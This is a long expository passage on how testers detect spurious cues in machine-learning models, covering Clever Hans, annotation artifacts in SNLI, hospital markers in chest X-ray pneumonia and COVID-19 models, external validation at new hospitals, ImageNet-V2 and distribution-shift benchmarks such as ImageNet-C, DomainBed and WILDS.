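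Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a classifier on only the second sentence of each pair. On SNLI, a large dataset of sentence pairs, it was right 67.0 per cent of the time, compared with 34.3 per cent for always giving the most common answer. They identified the cues afterwards by analysing the words. Crowdworkers had written the second sentences on request, and had used shortcuts to create contradictions, such as adding "nobody" or saying that someone was sleeping. "Cat" also signalled contradiction, probably because many of the original captions described dogs.

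Maguolo and Nanni (2020), in *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, did the same with chest films. Early in the pandemic, most researchers took all their COVID-19 films from one collection and their other films from elsewhere, so a model could score well by recognising the collection. Maguolo and Nanni blacked out the middle of every film, which hid most of the lungs, and trained a network to identify the source. Its score was the chance that it would rank a random film from one collection above a random film from another, where 0.5 is guessing. The network scored between 0.928 and 0.993 when distinguishing the COVID-19 collection from each of three others. To build this test, they had to know where the lungs are, but not what the network was using at the edges.

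Both studies trained new models on the reduced inputs, so they show what a model could learn from the data, but a model trained on whole films might still have used the lungs. Gururangan and colleagues also divided the SNLI test set into examples that their classifier got right and examples it got wrong. The best of three standard models given both sentences in each example scored 93.4 per cent on the first group and 72.7 on the second. This suggests that it used the same cues, although the first group might also be easier for other reasons.

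A tester can instead take a finished model and withhold part of its input. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked four leading models questions about images without showing them the images. Across six benchmarks, the models kept on average 70 to 80 per cent of the accuracy they had with the images. Random guessing explains some of that, since it gets a quarter of four-option questions right, but it can't explain another result. A small text-only model trained on the questions from a chest X-ray benchmark outscored both the leading image models and the radiologists on new questions. Other researchers had tried to remove questions answerable without the image by listing the types of clue that make this possible. Asadi and colleagues found that models could also exploit patterns outside those lists, so withholding the images revealed cues that a search for listed ones had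 missed.

Benchmarks differ widely in how much seeing the image improves accuracy. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports gains ranging from 1.2 percentage points in one domain to 77.3 in another. Where the gain is about one point, a high score is almost no evidence that the model used the image.

A model that can answer without the image may still use it when it is there. *Mirage Probes* (2026) points out that an answer alone doesn't show whether the model ignored the image it was given. The result also depends on how the tester removes the image. When Asadi and colleagues told a model that there was no image and asked it to guess, it did worse than when they just left the image out. A tester who used only the first method would have underestimated how well the model could answer from the questions alone.

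### Clever Hans

The most famous case of discovering a dependence before identifying the cue is that of Hans, a horse owned by a Mr von Osten in Berlin. Hans appeared to read, count and add, tapping out his answers with a hoof. In 1904 a commission looked for the known tricks and signals of animal trainers, including unintentional ones, and found none. It missed the cue Hans was using because that cue was not among those it checked for.

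In *Clever Hans*, Pfungst describes how he then asked the horse questions to which nobody present knew the answer. To test reading, he held up cards with numerals so that only the horse could see them. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst another, so that neither man knew the sum. Pfungst alternated these trials with ordinary ones so that tiredness could not explain the horse's failures.

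| Task | Correct when nobody knew the answer | Correct when the questioner knew |
|---|---|---|
| Reading numerals | 8% of 49 | 98% of 42 |
| Finding a written word | 0 of 12 | 14 of 14 |
| Adding two numbers | 3 of 31 | 29 of 31 |

Pfungst had decided in advance that if Hans failed, he would conclude that the horse depended on some stimulus from the questioner or the surroundings, and only then try to find out what it was. He next fitted Hans with large blinders. Hans was right in 6 per cent of the trials in which he certainly couldn't see the questioner, and in 89 per cent of those in which he could. Finally, Pfungst watched von Osten closely and saw the signal. The questioner leaned forward slightly when the tapping was due to start, and jerked his head up very slightly at the right number.

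So a tester can show that a cue exists without knowing what it is. But Pfungst did have a vaguer hypothesis, that the answer was coming from somebody who knew it. His test kept the right feature, the numeral on the card, and cut off every signal a person could give, whether by sight, sound or smell. It would not have detected a cue that needed no informed person, such as cards that always came in the same order.

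Even this broad precaution could fail. Hans answered four of 14 calendar questions correctly although the questioner didn't know the answers. The horse's keeper was standing nearby and had known those four dates. When Pfungst asked about dates the keeper couldn't work out, Hans stopped answering correctly.

### Tossing a coin

Medical researchers have long used randomised trials to deal with causes that nobody has listed. Chance decides which patients get the drug, so the two groups will be alike on average in age, diet and anything the researchers never thought to record. If the treated patients do better by more than luck would explain, their age or diet is not the reason.

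A tester who knows only the right feature can build a test if that feature can be assigned at random. Suppose the tester takes 1,000 films of healthy lungs, tosses a coin for each, and inserts a synthetic lesion when it lands heads. Whether a film has a lesion is then independent of its marker, its hospital and any other property it had beforehand. A model that relies only on such properties and labels a share h of the films "ill" will do so for about the same share of films with lesions and without. Its expected accuracy is therefore ½h + ½(1 − h), which is 50 per cent whatever h is. With 1,000 films, chance will typically shift the result by a percentage point or two.

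Pairs work even better, because the two versions of a film match exactly, not just on average. Random assignment is more useful when the tester can't use both versions, for example when the subject is a horse that might remember the question.

Neither method deals with cues that the insertion itself creates. A synthetic lesion may have a slightly blurred edge, and a model could detect the blur. In drug trials, where taking any pill can make patients feel better, researchers give the other group a placebo. They could similarly run the healthy films through the same editing program without adding a lesion, so that traces of editing appear in both groups.

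Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) came close to this design in *RoentMod*. Their program adds a chosen condition to a normal chest X-ray, and they compared each original with six edited versions. In all four models they tested, adding one condition changed the scores for the others. In one model, adding a lung mass raised the scores for every other condition by 20 to 58 percentile points. Cooke and colleagues conclude that the models use signs of one disease as a shortcut to another, a cue that few testers would have listed.

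The evidence is weaker than it looks, because Cooke and colleagues compared edited films with untouched ones and had no placebo. Two of the models tended to report fluid in the lungs on edited films whatever condition the program had added, which could be a reaction to the editing. The program also made unrequested changes. For most other conditions, an enlarged heart appeared in 35 to 50 per cent of the edited films, so a model that raised its score for an enlarged heart was often correct. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge this problem and add that some changes may be too subtle for a radiologist to see.

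### What else the editor changes

The argument for pairs assumes that an edit changes only the right feature, which is hard to achieve even in plain text. Li, Zhang and colleagues audited 100 pairs from a larger set of questions they had made before CORE-100, and only four met their standard for a minimal edit.

Edits can have a recognisable style. When Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT to tell original reviews from rewritten ones, it was right 77.3 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This does limited harm in their test, because the editors turned praise into complaint as often as the reverse, so the style didn't indicate which answer was correct. It does more harm when edits only ever add a disease, because a model can then use the style to predict the disease.

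A worse problem arises if the editor changes a cue along with the right feature. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, found that crowdworkers' edits had strengthened the link between words like "not" and contradiction. They were studying edited data for training, and on sentences where a negation was misleading, models trained on it scored 49.6 per cent, against 57.5 for models trained on the same amount of unedited data. Such edits can also undermine a test, because if an editor produces every contradiction by inserting "not", a model that looks only for "not" will get both the original and the edited version right.

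Editors also tend to change only a few things. Given a sentence about two children eating pizza, they might replace "eating" with "drinking" and never try replacing "two" with "three". A tester who uses those edits learns nothing about whether the model takes account of numbers. Joshi and He saw this effect in training, where a model trained only on inserted words scored 79.3 per cent on new insertions and 55.0 per cent on edits involving negation. Gardner and colleagues accept the general point and say that a contrast set can show that a model is wrong but can't confirm that it is right.

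These faults have weakened the case for training on edited data more than the case for testing with it. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) reports a negative result for training but still recommends such edits for finding gaps in test sets. Despite their criticism, Joshi and He support the reliabilist on the main issue. They observe that rival methods generally need some prior knowledge of the spurious correlations, whereas editing draws on people's knowledge of the right features.

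### When nobody knows the right feature

Sometimes nobody knows the right feature. Suppose researchers train a model on chest films that radiologists consider normal, to predict which patients will develop heart disease within five years. They hope it will pick up a sign that no radiologist has noticed. Since nobody knows what that sign looks like, nobody can draw it on a film or black it out. If the model depends on a faint texture near the collarbone, the researchers can't tell from the film whether the texture is a sign of future heart disease or a trace of one hospital's scanner. Contrast sets don't help, because experts would first have to list what the task involves, and here they can't.

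Partial knowledge can be enough. Maguolo and Nanni needed to know only where the lungs are. A researcher who controls the cause of a difference doesn't have to know what the difference looks like. For example, a laboratory could toss a coin to decide whether each dish of cells gets a drug, then have a model pick out the treated dishes from photographs. If the staff handle all the dishes alike and the model does clearly better than chance, the treatment must have changed the cells' appearance, even if no biologist can see how. But researchers can't assign heart disease at random, so those with the chest films have to use patients whose disease is already tied to age, hospital and other factors.

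## Do tests at new sites reveal cues that nobody suspected?

Tests at new sites sometimes reveal a cue that nobody suspected, but only if its link with the right answer happens to differ there. Medical researchers call this external validation. They try a finished model on data from another source, without naming any cue. They don't need to know the right feature either, so even the researchers who hope to predict heart disease from normal-looking films could do it with only films from a second hospital and a record of which patients fell ill.

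### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

The study that made the metal marker famous began as a test of this kind. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai and 3,807 from Indiana. They wanted to know how well a model trained on X-rays from one system would work on X-rays from another. They measured this by the area under the curve (AUC), the ranking score that Maguolo and Nanni used. Here it is the chance that a model ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random X-ray without it.

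| Trained on | New films from the same source | The other large hospital | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | | 0.815 |

Three of the five falls were statistically significant: the two between NIH and Mount Sinai, and the pooled model's fall at Indiana. The other two, also at Indiana, are weak evidence because only 39 of the films there showed pneumonia. The NIH model's 95 per cent confidence interval at Indiana, 0.644 to 0.807, is compatible with a large loss or a modest gain.

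The pooled model scored 0.815 in Indiana, at least as well as at either hospital whose films it was trained on. It scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai's films alone and 0.733 on NIH's alone. It seems to have done worst only when its Indiana score is compared with the 0.931 it reached by ranking films from both hospitals together. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2 per cent of Mount Sinai's films and 1.2 per cent of NIH's, so recognising the hospital helped a great deal in that combined ranking.

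After outside reviewers had seen the analysis, Zech and colleagues checked how well the hospital alone predicted pneumonia. They ranked every Mount Sinai film above every NIH film, regardless of what the films showed, and got an AUC of 0.861. Simple arithmetic gives nearly the same figure. About 91 per cent of the films with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and 80 per cent of those without came from NIH. If we draw one film of each kind, there is a 73 per cent chance that the pneumonia film came from Mount Sinai and the other from NIH, which the ranking gets right. There is a 25 per cent chance that both came from the same hospital, and then the ranking is right half the time. Adding 73 per cent to half of 25 per cent gives about 0.86.

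The test at Indiana was therefore not strictly necessary, since scoring the pooled model at each of its own hospitals reveals the same inflation. But a tester would score each hospital separately only after thinking of the hospital as a possible cue, while the Indiana test produced a lower score without anyone having to think of that.

### Varying the prevalence

Zech and colleagues then tested their suspicion that the model had learned to use the hospital as a cue because pneumonia was more common at one hospital than the other. They drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set 5 per cent of the patients had pneumonia, and only the share of those cases from each hospital changed.

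| Pneumonia at NIH | Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | AUC on the two hospitals together | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis in the training data, the better the models did at the hospitals they were trained on and the worse they did in Indiana. This is much better evidence about the cause than the original drop in performance, because the researchers deliberately changed one thing and kept the rest the same. It is also a targeted test, because they had already named the hospital as the cue to test.

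It did not establish which features of the films identified the hospital. A separate model, trained to name the hospital, was correct for more than 99.9 per cent of films from NIH and Mount Sinai. The heatmaps that highlighted the metal token came from this model, so they are evidence that the token identifies a hospital, but only indirect evidence that the pneumonia models used it. The model could also identify the hospital without the token. The researchers divided each NIH film into 49 regions and found that, on average, 36 of them were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95 per cent certainty. Someone who guessed that the token was the cue and painted over it would therefore have left most of the identifying information in place.

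Cues can also differ within a hospital. A model could distinguish Mount Sinai's inpatient films from its emergency films every time, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency films were in inverted colours, with air showing white. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they looked through the films by hand.

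### Tracing a fall to its causes

*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) is the most thorough investigation of such a drop in performance. The researchers built two datasets. The first combined 408 COVID-19 X-rays, gathered from scientific papers and websites, with NIH X-rays that predate the disease. The second had 1,596 COVID-19 X-rays and 96,270 others, all from the region of Valencia in Spain. Models trained on the first dataset lost about half of their predictive performance on the second. Models trained on the Spanish X-rays also did well on test images from their own dataset and badly on images from elsewhere, although the researchers had expected data from a single region to contain fewer spurious cues.

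A fall in performance doesn't by itself show that a model relies on a spurious cue, so DeGrave and colleagues tested other explanations. They tried simpler models, and they tried training on COVID-19 alone instead of on many diseases at once, but performance still fell. "COVID-19" might also have meant something different in each dataset. Films chosen for publication probably show visible signs of the disease, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, which can be positive when the lungs look normal. The researchers therefore counted a Spanish film as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, but the gap remained. They concluded that spurious cues were the best remaining explanation, which is reasonable, though it depends on their having considered every plausible alternative.

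To identify the cues, the researchers made heatmaps, which sometimes highlighted the lungs but also text markers, arrows, the edges of the film, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. They also trained a generative network to redraw films without COVID-19 to resemble the COVID-19 films, and vice versa. The network made the lungs cloudier or clearer, and cloudiness is a genuine sign of the disease, but it also added or removed markers and changed the brightness of the borders. The original models usually assigned a redrawn film to its new class, so the redrawing must have altered most of what those models relied on.

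Both methods only suggested cues, so DeGrave and colleagues checked the suggestions by editing films. They swapped the markers between a film with COVID-19 and a film without it. The model's odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the first film and rose about a million-fold for the second. They also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the odds for the first film as much as the marker had, and only four raised them more for the second. In another film without COVID-19, they moved the patient's shoulders to the top corners, where shoulders tend to appear in the COVID-19 films, and the odds rose about 700-fold. By this stage they were testing specific cues, which they had found by looking for the cause of an unexplained fall in performance.

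### Cues that carry over

Some cues cause no fall in a model's score at a new site. DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to recognise a patient's sex and the projection (whether the X-rays passed through the chest from front to back or from back to front), and these networks still worked well on films from new hospitals. If men were more likely than women to have COVID-19 at both places, a model could use sex as a cue at both, and its external score would be partly due to sex. The positioning of patients, which the shoulder experiment had shown to matter, also differed between positive and negative films in a similar way in both datasets. As with the marker at West, the same unwanted cue can then raise both the internal and the external score.

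DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of their models' performance came from genuine signs of COVID-19, but their evidence doesn't quite establish this. Networks can recognise sex, but that doesn't mean the COVID-19 models used it, and nobody measured how much each cue contributed. The evidence does show that a model can rely on spurious cues for part of its score at a new hospital, so a good external result is not enough to show that the model is detecting the disease.

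Zech and colleagues describe a case in which testing at more hospitals might not help. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, and the tube is visible on the X-ray. A model that detects tubes would perform well at almost any hospital, because nearly all of them use this treatment. But it would miss a collapsed lung in an emergency patient who has no tube yet and still needs a diagnosis. To expose this cue, a tester would have to include patients who haven't yet been given a tube, and these might be in the same hospital.

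### After the known cues are gone

Researchers who know about markers and borders can remove them before training. In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks on COVID-19 X-Rays* (2021), Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues tried to do this with 655 films of COVID-19 and 1,069 of other pneumonia. They avoided images copied from publications. They also avoided a collection of children's films that many earlier studies had used for comparison, because a model could have distinguished those from adult COVID-19 films by chest size. They kept only frontal views and cropped each film to the area around the lungs.

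When the COVID-19 films came from Germany and the others from NIH, the model had an AUC of 1.00 on new films from those sources and 0.38 on films from elsewhere. When both kinds came from the Valencia region, the AUCs were 0.96 and 0.63. Harder films would normally push the AUC towards 0.5, the level of guessing, but an AUC of 0.38 means the model tended to rank patients the wrong way round, which a reversed cue would cause.

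Nobody knows what the cue was. Ben Ahmed and colleagues found their heatmaps inconclusive. They suggested that very ill patients might lie down for their X-rays, that a hospital might reserve one machine for its COVID-19 ward, or that the images might have been processed in some unknown way. In their tests, the model trained on Spanish films recognised 88 per cent of COVID-19 films from Arkansas, compared with 68 per cent for the model trained on German and NIH films. The Spanish-trained model may have learned more about the disease, or its cue may also have worked on the Arkansas films, and the scores are compatible with both explanations.

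Contrast and sharpness are plausible candidates for the cues that remain after cropping, because they depend on the machine and its settings and affect the lungs as much as the rest of the film. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, built detectors for them. They randomly split 46,894 normal films into two halves, altered the contrast or sharpness of one half, and trained a network to tell the halves apart. Since no film showed disease, the network could learn only the alteration. They then used the detectors to separate COVID-19 films from the rest in several existing datasets. In three datasets from hospitals, the detectors did little better than guessing. In COVIDx, a popular public collection, the sharpness detector had an AUC of 0.84 and the contrast detector 0.81.

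They also compared a COVID-19 model trained on COVIDx with one trained on films from Henry Ford Health in the United States, where the positive and negative films came from the same hospitals in the same months:

| Trained on | Internal test | Wisconsin | Valencia | Multi-hospital US collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Henry Ford | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

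Anyone who had only the internal scores would have picked the worse model. Computing the external scores didn't require a hypothesis about contrast, but the scores don't confirm one. The detectors show that contrast and sharpness were available as cues in COVIDx, but Zhang and colleagues did not show that the COVIDx model used them, and the dataset's two classes also differ in other ways. Each detector also works for only one suspected cue.

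Cleaning data on a larger scale has the same limitation. In *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, Selby, González Solares and colleagues (2025) used data from 39 centres to develop software that finds and removes potential shortcuts. In one test, it removed every annotation from 88.5 per cent of the films. But radiologists and data scientists had first listed what it should look for.

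### A fall without a spurious cue

Outside medicine, ImageNet classifiers showed a large fall in accuracy on a test that nobody had designed to cause one. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) made a second test set, now known as ImageNet-V2, by copying the original procedure as closely as they could. They took photographs from the same website, uploaded at around the same time, and again paid crowdworkers to pick out those that showed the right object. Accuracy on the 10,000 new photographs was typically 11 to 14 percentage points lower than on the old ones. The best model's accuracy fell from 82.9 to 72.2 per cent.

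Recht and colleagues concluded, by ruling out other explanations, that the fall in accuracy came from some difference between the old and new photographs. If it had come from years of tuning models to the old test set, later models, which had been tuned more, should have gained less on the new photographs. But each extra point on the old test came with about 1.1 points on the new one, and the models stayed in nearly the same order. Chance could not explain the fall either, since the margin of error was about one point.

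They suspected the crowdworkers' part in the selection. For each photograph they had recorded the selection frequency, which is the share of crowdworkers who picked it. The average for the old photographs was 71 per cent. From the same pool of candidates, they made three test sets with different frequencies:

| Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| 73% | −11.8 points |
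| 85% | −3.2 points |
| 93% | +2.1 points |

So a small change in how people chose the photographs could produce or remove the whole drop in scores. Yet the first set had almost the same selection frequency as the original, and models still scored much lower on it. Recht and colleagues could not say what made its photographs harder, but mentioned object size, unusual poses and colour filters as possibilities.

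In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues found that the two sets matched less closely than they seemed to. Only about ten people had judged each photograph, so an unclear one could get many votes by chance. Suppose a pool has 900 unclear photographs, which half of all people would pick, and 100 clear ones, which 90 per cent would pick. If ten people judge each, about 10 unclear photographs and 74 clear ones will get nine or ten votes. In a pool with 100 unclear photographs and 900 clear ones, the figures would be 1 and 662. Both groups of high scorers have nine or ten votes per photograph, but a much larger share of the first group is unclear. The new candidates resembled the first pool because they came almost straight from the website, while ImageNet's creators had already filtered the old photographs for quality.

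In 40 new judgements of each photograph, people picked the old ones 85.2 per cent of the time and the new ones 80.7 per cent. After correcting for the bias, Engstrom and colleagues could not account for 3.6 points (give or take 1.5) of the 11.7-point fall. Most of the fall therefore came from photographs that people also found less clear. The right feature is harder to see in these photographs, so a model can do worse on them without relying on a spurious cue. Such a cue might contribute to the remaining 3.6 points, but the scores do not show that it does.

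### Reading the score at a new hospital

Labels and image selection affect medical scores too, and can raise them. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two models on NIH films. One model's average AUC fell from 0.857 to 0.824 at Stanford, over the eight findings labelled at both places, but rose from 0.829 to 0.893 in Hanoi, over ten findings. They attribute the rise to better labels. Five radiologists had agreed on the Hanoi labels, whereas software had extracted the NIH ones from written reports. *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (2026), on a competition for X-ray models, reports that every entry scored higher on the outside films than on the internal ones. It warns against taking this as proof that the models generalise, because the organisers had specially selected the outside films and had radiologists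 confirm them.

A rise or a small fall can therefore hide a cue that has stopped working, if something else about the new films makes them easier. It can also hide a practical failure. At Stanford, Chapagai and colleagues' first model still ranked films well for oedema, or fluid in the lungs, with an AUC above 0.82. But with the cut-off score chosen at NIH, it caught less than 1 per cent of oedema cases, down from 42 per cent.

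Large drops in performance are ambiguous as well. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* describes a model that correctly cleared 94 per cent of patients without the condition in its internal test, but only 70 per cent in a group of older trauma patients. The model may have relied on a cue that failed in this group, or older patients' images may be harder to read.

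External tests have become more common, though most models still don't get one. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 572 studies of models that use patients' records to predict deterioration in intensive care. Researchers had tested the model at a new hospital in 84 of them. The AUC fell by 0.037 on average, but the changes ranged from a loss of 0.391 to a gain of 0.140. Of the 84 studies, 70 used one or both of the same two American datasets. A model could therefore pass many external tests by relying on a cue that works in both datasets but fails at other hospitals.

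Testers can also hide a cue unintentionally by making their sites more alike. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) compared models across four large X-ray collections, using only films taken from back to front because differences in projection are a known cause of drops in performance. The remaining drops were still substantial and were easier to interpret, but the comparison could not reveal whether a model relied on projection.

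*From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (2026) reports one of the best results, an average AUC of 0.994 for a Thai system at its home hospital and 0.970 on 5,992 cases from 13 other hospitals. This result is useful because a system that relied on a cue specific to one hospital's scanner would probably have scored much lower at the others. But the test might not have exposed reliance on chest tubes or any other cue that goes with disease throughout Thailand.

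Nobody had to name a cue to design these tests, which is a point in the reliabilist's favour. But a test could detect a cue only if the relevant things differed between the sites, and in most cases nobody had arranged for them to differ. To interpret a good score, a tester needs hypotheses about which possible cues, such as the scanner, the projection, the proportion of men or the stage of treatment, had a different relation to the disease at the new hospital.

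## Do standard benchmarks of distribution shift escape the problem?

Standard benchmarks of distribution shift don't escape the problem. A benchmark is a public set of test data with an agreed way of scoring, so a developer who uses one doesn't have to think of a cue or find a second hospital. But somebody chose the changes it contains, and it can expose only the cues whose link with the correct answer is altered by those changes.

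### How researchers build benchmarks

Some benchmarks damage existing images. Hendrycks and Dietterich made ImageNet-C by using software to corrupt ImageNet's test photographs. ImageNet-C has 15 types of corruption, each at five levels of severity, in four groups: random noise, blur, simulated weather, and digital effects such as compression. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) describe corruptions of this sort in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*. The labels stay the same because the corruptions don't change which object is in the photograph.

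Other benchmarks use data from several domains, which are sets of examples of the same task collected under different conditions. Researchers train a model on some domains and test it on one they left out, such as a new hospital. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a collection of seven such datasets. One of them, PACS, has photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. Another, Terra Incognita, has pictures of wild animals from automatic cameras at four locations. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) assembled ten datasets from practical uses, such as finding tumours on slides from different hospitals. On one of the ten, a model correctly classified land use in 55.3 per cent of satellite images from the Americas and 32.8 per cent of those from Africa.

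The benchmarks' designers mostly took their domains from existing records, such as which hospital made a slide. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025) that these datasets come with no information about which spurious correlations they contain or are likely to contain.

ColoredMNIST, which is also in DomainBed, is different because its designers planted the cue, by giving handwritten digits one of two colours. The colour matches the label 90 per cent of the time in one domain, 80 per cent in another and 10 per cent in the third. According to *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022), standard algorithms did well on the first two domains and badly on the third. So whether ColoredMNIST exposes a model's reliance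 on colour depends on which domain the tester leaves out of training.

### Blurring the marker

Suppose a tester moderately blurs all the chest films from North and South. The marker's position still matches the diagnosis for 90 per cent of the patients, and the metal marker is bright enough to see easily through the blur, so the marker model would still be 90 per cent accurate. Cloudy patches in the lungs are fainter, so the lung model might fall to 75 per cent, and the test would then rank the wrong model first.

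A corruption can also expose a spurious cue. Noise heavy enough to hide the token would reduce the marker model's accuracy to chance, and a model that relied on fine texture from a particular scanner would probably do badly on blurred films. But this happens only if the corruption damages the cue more than the right feature. A corruption test therefore exposes a spurious cue only by luck, though it does measure how well a model copes with damaged images, which is useful if the images will be damaged in use.

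### From one kind of damage to another

Mintun and colleagues studied whether success on ImageNet-C carried over to other corruptions. Developers aren't supposed to train on the benchmark's own corruptions, so they train on images altered in other ways, but these alterations can still resemble the benchmark's. For instance, overlaying shifted copies of an image produces something much like motion blur, and a model trained on such images did better on motion blur even though it hadn't been trained on any.

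The researchers then built 30 new corruptions from common filters and kept the ten least like those in ImageNet-C. They adjusted the severity so that an ordinary model made about as many errors on the new set as on the old one, 57.7 and 58.1 per cent. Three training methods reduced the error by the following amounts:

| Training method | Improvement on ImageNet-C | Improvement on the new corruptions |
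|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment | 3.1 points | 2.0 points |
| AugMix | 8.9 points | 5.3 points |
| Patch Gaussian | 8.8 points | 1.1 points |

Patch Gaussian adds noise to square patches of the training images, and noise is one of the four groups in ImageNet-C. Developers who looked only at ImageNet-C would have thought Patch Gaussian about as good as AugMix. Results on the new set also depend on which corruptions it includes. Mintun and colleagues calculated that without two of the ten, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have been almost level with ordinary training. Still, AugMix kept more than half of its advantage, so training against one set of corruptions can give some protection against others.

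In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) looked for the same kind of transfer from edited images to unedited ones. They tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. The edited images included corrupted images, images changed in artistic style, and adversarial examples, which have tiny changes calculated to fool a model. The unedited ones included images from ImageNet-V2, video frames, and photographs of objects in unusual scenes.

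A better model usually scores higher everywhere, so the researchers didn't simply compare scores on the new images. They fitted a curve β that predicts a standard model's accuracy on the shifted data from its accuracy on the ordinary test, and defined a model's effective robustness as

ρ = (accuracy on shifted data) − β(accuracy on the ordinary test).

A model has positive effective robustness if it does better on the shifted data than we would expect from its score on the standard test. The correlation between effective robustness on corrupted images and on ImageNet-V2 was only 0.24, and between adversarial examples and ImageNet-V2 it was −0.05. Some corruptions, such as changes in brightness, predicted effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 better than others, but none predicted it consistently.

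Mintun and colleagues note that another team, using different corruptions and photographs, reached a more favourable conclusion about transfer. They suggest that robustness carries over when the artificial change looks like the real one. This is plausible, but to use it, a tester has to know what the real change will look like. The models in both studies are now old, so the figures are a poor guide to current ones. There is still reason to expect weak transfer, though, because blurring an image and photographing a different scene can affect entirely different cues.

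### Accuracy on the line

Researchers had invented many training methods meant to help models work in unfamiliar domains, often by discouraging reliance on features whose link with the label varied between domains. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared these methods with carefully tuned ordinary training under the same conditions, and ordinary training did as well as any of them across DomainBed's seven datasets. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) attributes most of the earlier gains to inconsistent evaluation.

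Either the special methods failed to remove spurious cues, or removing them helped little on these datasets. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) supports the second explanation. The paper plotted models' accuracy on familiar data against their accuracy on shifted data, for ordinary photographs, satellite images and wildlife pictures, among others. The points lay close to a rising line, so a model that was better on familiar data was predictably better on shifted data too.

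Many researchers took this as evidence that spurious cues matter little in practice. If models improved on familiar data by relying more on cues that fail elsewhere, the models that did best on familiar data should do worst on shifted data. Teney, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-World Datasets*, quote an earlier large study that looked for this trade-off and never saw it.

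The earlier formula for a model's accuracy shows when this argument works. Take models that differ only in the share of cases they decide by the cue. As before, the cue agrees with the label 95 per cent of the time on familiar data, and the right feature 90 per cent. On shifted data the right feature is as good as before, and the cue either keeps its link with the label or becomes uninformative:

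| Share decided by the cue | Accuracy on familiar data | Shifted data, cue still at 95% | Shifted data, cue at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 40% | 92% | 92% | 74% |
| 80% | 94% | 94% | 58% |

If a shift makes the cue uninformative, the model that is most accurate on familiar data is the least accurate on shifted data. But if the cue still predicts the label, models with higher accuracy on familiar data also have higher accuracy on shifted data, even when they rely heavily on the cue. A positive correlation between the two accuracies may therefore mean only that the benchmark left the cue predictive.

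Accuracy on familiar and shifted data can fall on a straight line even when the benchmark has broken a cue the models use. Suppose every model decides 40 per cent of its cases by the cue, but some models are better than others at detecting the right feature, whose agreement with the label ranges from 80 to 90 per cent. Accuracy on familiar data then ranges from 86 to 92 per cent. If the cue becomes uninformative, accuracy on shifted data ranges from 68 to 74 per cent. The points still lie on a straight rising line, although every model loses 18 points. The line shows only that the better models' advantage doesn't come from a cue that fails. To learn how much all the models rely on such a cue, a tester would have to explain the overall drop, which might also come from harder images.

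### When a benchmark can expose a cue

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that the rising line comes from badly chosen test data. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal reliance on spurious features, and call a benchmark misspecified if it doesn't meet them. A related paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, states a condition of this kind informally: the correlation between the cue and the label must reverse on the shifted data, or become weak enough compared with the noise. Changing the data is not enough by itself, because a cue whose accuracy fell from 95 to 92 per cent in the table above would still be more accurate than the right feature, and models that relied on it would still score higher.

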